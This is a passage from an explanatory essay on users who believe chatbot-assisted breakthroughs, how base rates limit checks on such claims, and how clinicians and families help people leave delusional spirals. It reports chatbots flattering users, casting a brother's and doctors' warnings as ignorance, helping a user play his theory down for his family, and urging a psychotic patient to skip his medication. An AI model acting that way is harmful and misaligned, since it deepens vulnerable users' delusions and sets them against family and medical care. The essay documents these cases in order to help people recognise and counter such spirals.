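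These records don't make Marta's claim more credible, though. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors and used a lot of computing power. The larger number has 270 digits, while the one her colleague gave her has 617.

The third example settled a historical question. Some of the most widely used encryption relies on elliptic curves that the US government published in 2000, along with unexplained starting values, called seeds, from the National Security Agency (NSA). Some people suspected a hidden weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee had scrambled a joke sentence to make the seeds, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

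With Claude's help, a team at Anthropic found that the story was wrong and that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own version of the procedure to verify the claim, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

A matching output is strong evidence here because each seed is 20 bytes long, which allows about 10⁴⁸ possibilities, while 1997 and 1998 contain only about 63 million seconds. Trying every one of those seconds with the wrong procedure would have practically no chance of producing even one published seed. Valsorda also found that the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the government published, and nobody knows why the others are missing.

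All three answers were hard to find and easy to check. Schneier thinks AI is good at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing, so we should expect many of its clearest successes to be of this kind.

Suppose that a user and a chatbot develop a theory that consciousness is "recursive coherence", and that the chatbot has it. A wrong key fails to produce readable text, and wrong factors give the wrong product, but researchers don't agree on a measurement that would settle whether this theory is true. Because the chatbot learned from text by conscious people, it might say that it is conscious even if the theory were false. The theory may still be true, but the successes in code-breaking and factoring give no reason to believe it.

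### What a base rate does to a good test

The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. It limits how much we can learn from any imperfect check, not just from a chatbot's praise. Suppose again that 1 claimed breakthrough in 1,000 is real, and that a check passes 90% of real claims and 1% of false ones. Of 100,000 claims, 90 real ones and 999 false ones pass, so a claim that passes has only about an 8% chance of being real.

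If real discoveries are now ten times as common among such claims because of AI, the same check becomes much more persuasive. The table shows these two cases and two more. All the numbers are invented.

| Claims that are real | False claims that pass the check | Chance that a claim is real after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 15% |
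| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 99.9% |

If better models also make false claims more convincing, most of the improvement disappears, as the third row shows. The last row is more like checking a factored number. Almost no false claims pass, so the base rate hardly matters, and people could accept Church's claim without believing that amateurs with chatbots are usually right.

Nobody has measured how often claims of AI-assisted discoveries turn out to be true, and the rate depends on who is making the claim. Maier says Alpöge's announcement differed from the usual claims about the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge was a serious number theorist and had released code that a computer could check. His success raises the rate for people in that position, but it would be a mistake to apply the higher rate to everyone who develops a theory with a chatbot.

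Marta could easily make this mistake, because her chatbot can now truthfully tell her that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The news is a fair reason to raise her starting estimate slightly, once. But it isn't evidence about her method, since it would be just as true if the method were worthless.

### More papers, and smoother ones

Better models could also increase both true and false claims. If both rose tenfold, the percentages in the table would stay the same, but 9,990 false claims would pass the first check instead of 999, and experts would have no more time to read them.

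By 2025, eggsyntax was warning that scientists were "being flooded with an unprecedented number of claimed breakthroughs". There is better evidence about ordinary research papers. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* describes a study of papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before journals have reviewed it. Kusumegi, De Vaan and colleagues, who published the study in *Science* in December 2025, asked a language model to rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then used the differences in vocabulary to estimate which later papers contained AI-generated writing. The estimated share of such papers rose from zero to around 30% between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Researchers who started using AI produced later papers 30% to 80% faster than those who didn't.

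Before chatbots, papers written in more complex language were more likely to be published in a journal. That link disappeared once chatbots arrived, and De Vaan says that polished, complex writing now often accompanies work that journals don't accept. Editors who used to get some information from the quality of the prose have therefore lost an easy check, as in the table's third row.

The study uses publication as its measure of quality, and it covers authors who post on arXiv, probably few of whom have ever believed they broke the internet's encryption. There is less evidence about personal claims. LessWrong has a public page of rejected posts, and one of the standard reasons for rejection is that the writing "seems likely in a 'LLM sycophancy trap'". Such posts are presumably not rare, since moderators have a standard reason for rejecting them. But even a full count of rejections wouldn't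 show how often such claims are true, because moderators can reject a post for how it reads without checking its claim.

Real discoveries take up experts' time too. The hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which Moshkovitz had worked for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first impression that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The proof had a Lean certificate, but a badly written paper from a stranger without one would probably have gone unread.

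AI also makes some checking faster. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. If models keep getting better at finding mistakes, they may save experts more time than the extra claims take up, but nobody has compared the two.

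### What it costs to say no

A busy expert has good reason to ignore most claimed breakthroughs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert receives 1,000 claims, one of which is real, and that reading each one properly takes ten hours. Reading them all would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, which the expert could otherwise spend on research and students.

But how somebody came up with an idea doesn't determine whether it is right, and a blanket rule against AI-assisted work would now reject important results. Another of LessWrong's standard reasons for rejecting work is that it is "LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant". Taken literally, that would exclude the spanning tree paper. eggsyntax, who wanted people to doubt their breakthroughs, also objected to readers on Twitter and Reddit who mocked the idea of using chatbots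 in science.

Rejecting papers because they sound like AI would also be unfair to non-native English speakers. The productivity gains in the *Science* study were largest among researchers in Asian countries, and De Vaan attributes this to most of them not being native speakers. Many of them may use a chatbot to describe sound results. A reader who rejects anything in a chatbot's style would reject their work along with the false breakthroughs.

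Aaronson expects people to seize on any small difference between a Lean proof and its written version to declare AI's results fallacious, and says he has run out of patience with them. He is right that people who refuse to believe a well-checked proof are also holding to a belief against the evidence. But it is sensible to ask whether a Lean theorem matches the paper's title, and in some of OpenAI's papers it didn't.

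A quick test helps both the expert and the authors. Suppose each of the 1,000 authors has to supply something an expert can check in five minutes, and the check is as good as the one in the table's first row. The checks take about 83 hours. About 11 claims pass, and reading those takes another 110 hours. The expert has a 90% chance of finding the real discovery in less than 200 hours, without needing to know who has a degree or who used a chatbot. Tomokiyo could judge Church's solution this way, even though Church was new to the field.

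Outsiders lose most under such a system when their ideas are right but can't be tested in five minutes. A new theory of gravity might take specialists years to assess. Chandrasekaran's paper got their attention within days, no doubt helped by his post at Stanford. An equally good theory from a retired engineer would probably get none, so a real discovery could go unnoticed. Better models might eventually reduce that unfairness by giving every such paper a careful first reading.

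## Why does outside criticism often fail, and what helps people change their minds?

People in a delusional spiral often hear good criticism, take it back to the chatbot and come away reassured. Allan Brooks's older brother saw during one visit that something was wrong, but Brooks carried on. No trial has compared ways of helping people in this situation. The available advice comes from individual cases, former users and what clinicians know about other kinds of psychosis.

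### What ChatGPT did with the brother's warning

Brooks's brother suspected that Brooks was manic. In its reply, much of which Milton quotes, ChatGPT first sympathised with Brooks for sharing something real and getting "dismissal instead of curiosity", treating his brother's worry about his health as a fault.

The reply also reassured Brooks that "not everyone is ready to glimpse what's under the veil". ChatGPT had told him in their first conversation that he had "pierced the veil". His brother's doubts were now consistent with that story, because if only a few people could see the truth, most relatives would object.

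Then the chatbot offered to help Brooks write a simple "translation" of the story for his brother, and said that Brooks didn't need his brother to believe him. Brooks was already playing down the theory at home. If his brother heard only a modest version, he would have less to object to and might think the problem was passing.

An objection should lower someone's confidence if it is more likely when they are wrong than when they are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brother would suspect mania in nine out of ten men with a false breakthrough, but in only three out of ten with a real one. His warning would cut the odds that the discovery is real to a third of what they were. But if Brooks accepts that people who aren't ready for a real discovery would object to it just as often, the warning no longer counts against the theory for him. If he thinks real discoveries provoke more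 resistance than false ones, the warning counts in its favour.

A better reply would have asked how Brooks was sleeping and eating. He was doing both badly, which supported his brother.

In the British case reported by Shah and Morrin, ChatGPT responded to doctors' opinions in much the same way. When the patient asked why he was in hospital, it replied that his experience could look like mania to people "without the full context of your inner awakening". When he asked whether its answers were right, it replied that they were "correct for your situation". He later wrote that he had trusted it because AI had been reliable at home and at work for years, and that he had started to ignore his family, friends and doctors.

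Critics also spend less time with the user than the chatbot does. A relative may object once over dinner, but the chatbot can keep rebutting that objection all night. Gemini succeeded where the brother had failed partly because Brooks kept bringing it ChatGPT's rebuttals, and it answered each one.

Other research also suggests it helps to keep answering. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which conversations of several turns reduced belief in conspiracy theories more durably than one-off fact-checks. The participants weren't in delusional spirals, so the result may not apply to someone like Brooks.

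### Why the person may not want to know

One reader found the LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* while deep in a project of their own. The warning signs matched the project closely, and the reader felt crushed and humiliated. But the project was a broad theory in the style of early cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, and the chatbot seemed only to have helped organise the reasoning. This difference half convinced the reader that the warning didn't apply, so they kept working, but with a constant sense of dread.

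The experts the reader wrote to never answered. Posting the ideas publicly might have brought criticism, but the reader didn't want to give them away in case they were good. The reader decided to write the work up for peer review instead, because referees would have to make an honest attempt to judge it.

That was a sensible decision, and the theory may even have been good. But the story shows how easily someone can decide that a general warning doesn't apply to them, because every project differs in some way from the typical false breakthrough, and its author knows those differences best.

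Anthony Tan, a technology founder, had written a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions. In late 2024, he and ChatGPT developed a moral theory that was supposed to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI follow human values. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Tan recalls that he knew about a teenager who had died by suicide after heavy chatbot use, but saw no connection with himself because his own conversations were intellectual and less emotional.

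Tan told his friends about the project but gave few details because he wanted to perfect the theory first. They were supportive, but they hadn't heard enough to criticise it. He writes that after a spiral, "You're just plain old you," whereas the theory had made him feel chosen and essential to humanity's survival.

Giving up the belief can also mean admitting a large loss. Joe Alary, who thought he was close to a grand unified theory of physics, lost 60 pounds in weight over five months and spent more than $25,000. The spending gave him a reason to hope that the programmers were wrong, though it was not evidence for the theory. When he finally understood that his files contained nothing useful, he deleted them, sat on the floor and wept.

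Embarrassment makes it harder for people to change their minds. In Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project says people don't want to admit that something has manipulated them, and he compares leaving a spiral to leaving an abusive relationship. A critic who makes someone feel stupid therefore gives them another reason to defend their theory.

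### What clinicians ask

Doctors can't deal with a chatbot's influence if they don't know about it. The Danish man's psychiatrist didn't learn the details until months after his discharge.

The Anxiety and Depression Association of America publishes questions for clinicians to ask about how long and at what hours a patient uses a chatbot, which subjects keep coming up, what the patient gets from it, and whether it has replaced friends or therapy. Clinicians can also ask to see the transcript. Olisaeloka and colleagues add questions about how much the patient trusts the chatbot or treats it as a person, and whether use increases around sleepless nights, intoxication or stress.

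Tone also matters, because someone who expects a lecture may not mention the chatbot. Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) reports on a paper that recommends asking what patients found helpful as well as what went wrong.

### The patient whose medicine seemed not to work

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. His doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed daily tablets of paliperidone, an antipsychotic. After six weeks he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah.

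A peer-support worker won his trust and found out what he and Noah talked about. Noah had repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The medicine seemed to be failing at least partly because he wasn't taking it regularly.

With his and his parents' agreement, the team switched him to a long-acting injection, which he needed only once a month after two starting doses. They told him they were worried that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but they didn't argue about whether Noah was right. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, they explained how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with users.

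He and the team also wrote a safety plan. He would delete his chat history, switch off memory and use the chatbot only for short, supervised tasks. For company and support, he would rely mainly on an in-person group for people with social anxiety.

Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he began to complain that Noah had misled him about the medicine. Since the team changed so much at once, we can't tell what helped most. His stability closely followed whether he kept up the injections, which suggests the medicine was important. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that there is no specific evidence yet on patients whose chatbots discourage treatment, and that they borrowed their approach from general practice.

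### Sleep, medicine and time away

The California woman who believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT recovered twice. Pierre and colleagues report that her delusions first disappeared during a week in hospital, where she took an antipsychotic and medicine to help her sleep. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after she lost sleep while travelling, the same delusion returned. She went back to hospital, restarted the antipsychotic and left after three days without persistent delusions.

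Her relapse is a good reason to watch all four factors, but it doesn't show which one was the cause. She was using GPT-5 by then and found it "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o, so a less compliant chatbot didn't prevent the relapse.

Clinicians disagree about how strictly to limit chatbot use. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, says in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* that reducing or ending it should be the first treatment. He wants to act early because he thinks a delusion can be treated but not reversed once the patient is completely convinced of it. His view seems too pessimistic for some of these patients. The Danish man had no symptoms and a full-time job seven months after leaving hospital, although he could still relapse.

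Quitting the chatbot isn't always enough either. The Japanese neurologist's delusions continued after he stopped using ChatGPT. The researchers cited in Managed Healthcare Executive don't recommend avoiding AI altogether, because they expect it to become part of everyday life. Morrin and colleagues suggest using chatbots less overnight, changing their settings so they challenge the user more, sleeping better, spending more time with other people and getting outside checks on new beliefs. They recommend standard psychosis care for acute delusions, but say best practice is less clear for people who are only drifting towards them.

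A few days away from the chatbot can also help show what is sustaining the belief. If the person becomes less certain, the conversations were probably contributing. If the person remains certain, Morrin and colleagues think an underlying vulnerability to psychosis may be involved.

Taking a chatbot away from an adult against their will raises legal questions. The British hospital's "no ChatGPT" plan limited the patient's right to receive information. His doctors considered this justified because he was too ill to make the decision himself, and they kept the restriction temporary and under review. Families usually have no such power, so they need the person's agreement.

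### What friends and families can do

Even a friend with the skills to check someone's work may not change their mind. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes how Michael asked on social media for a second opinion on a programming project. His friend David found that the code either didn't run or did nothing. Michael then sent him thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations and talked about a flaw he said he had found in physics as if it were obvious. David felt as though he were talking to a cult member, and knew of no handbook for what to say next.

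The approach used with the 19-year-old is worth trying. A wife can say that her husband hasn't slept properly for a week and missed their daughter's birthday. He can't easily dismiss that by saying she doesn't understand quantum physics. In *Supporting Someone in an AI Spiral*, Micky Small, a former user who now helps other families, warns that shaming people or telling them to "just stop" backfires. Her advice is based on experience and appears on a page promoting her course, but it fits what people say about embarrassment.

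Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at the University of Michigan, compares the problem to *folie à deux*, in which one person's delusion spreads to someone close to them. Such cases often end only when the second person gets away from the first. A relative can help by making time away from the chatbot more attractive, for example with a weekend trip, a regular meal or company late at night.

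### The Human Line Project

The Human Line Project tries to offer this kind of company through an online group. At first, members spent much of their time studying transcripts and learning how language models work, according to Michigan Public (2026). They now mainly support one another, and the moderators stress that the group doesn't replace therapy. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that members are online at all hours, so someone tempted to go back to a chatbot at night can talk to a person instead. The group also holds four video meetings a week.

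Moderators meet applicants by video first, because people still deep in a spiral used to join and post long, AI-written defences of their theories. New members write an introduction and can read everyone else's. Some go back to their chatbot, and the moderators contact them to say they can return to the group. Families have a separate channel, because listening to somebody who still half believes can be painful for someone whose spouse has just left for similar reasons.

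Recognising their own experience in someone else's story seems to help people change their minds. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, spent six months believing that he and ChatGPT were teaching all language models to feel empathy. ChatGPT told him he was the only person qualified to do it. Then he saw Brooks on CNN and realised that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both men. A chatbot that tells many people they are uniquely important can't be right about all of them, so Nicholls had a reason to doubt the praise without judging the theory.

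But recognition doesn't always change people's minds. The LessWrong reader recognised the project and continued, and Dupré reports that Brooks gets as many emails from people who insist he really was onto something as from people like Nicholls.

Brisson and Brooks say the group has the most success with people who have already begun to doubt. Some of these people might have recovered without the group, so we can't tell from the success stories how much it helps. The moderators also find scientific delusions easier to challenge than spiritual ones, because a test can sometimes prove a scientific claim wrong. One moderator, who goes by Dex, lost his marriage after his wife came to believe she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He has helped other people out of their spirals but is still looking for a way to change her mind.

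### Medical help or a test?

Someone who hasn't slept for days, talks about suicide, threatens other people or acts on fears of being followed needs a doctor or an ambulance before anyone tries to settle the physics or mathematics. In the United States, the person or a worried relative can call or text the crisis line 988. Taylor says that people who get specialised care soon after psychosis begins are more likely to do well.

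After Tan sent them paranoid messages, his roommate and another friend persuaded him to go to hospital without having to refute his moral theory, and together they called 911. He had taken cannabis, hadn't slept for several days and had been through a milder breakdown before. He is sure going to hospital prevented something worse.

In the psychotic version of Marta's story, her husband should therefore leave the factoring method alone and get her to a doctor.

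If she is sleeping and working, and her only problem is overconfidence, she doesn't need a psychiatrist. Her colleague can give her the 617-digit number and ask her to write down, before she runs the program, what a failure would mean. If she is in a spiral, she also needs sleep and a few days away from the chatbot, and the colleague should stay in touch after the test fails. If she comes back with the chatbot's explanation that rounding errors caused the failure, he can show her that a program working with whole numbers doesn't round them.
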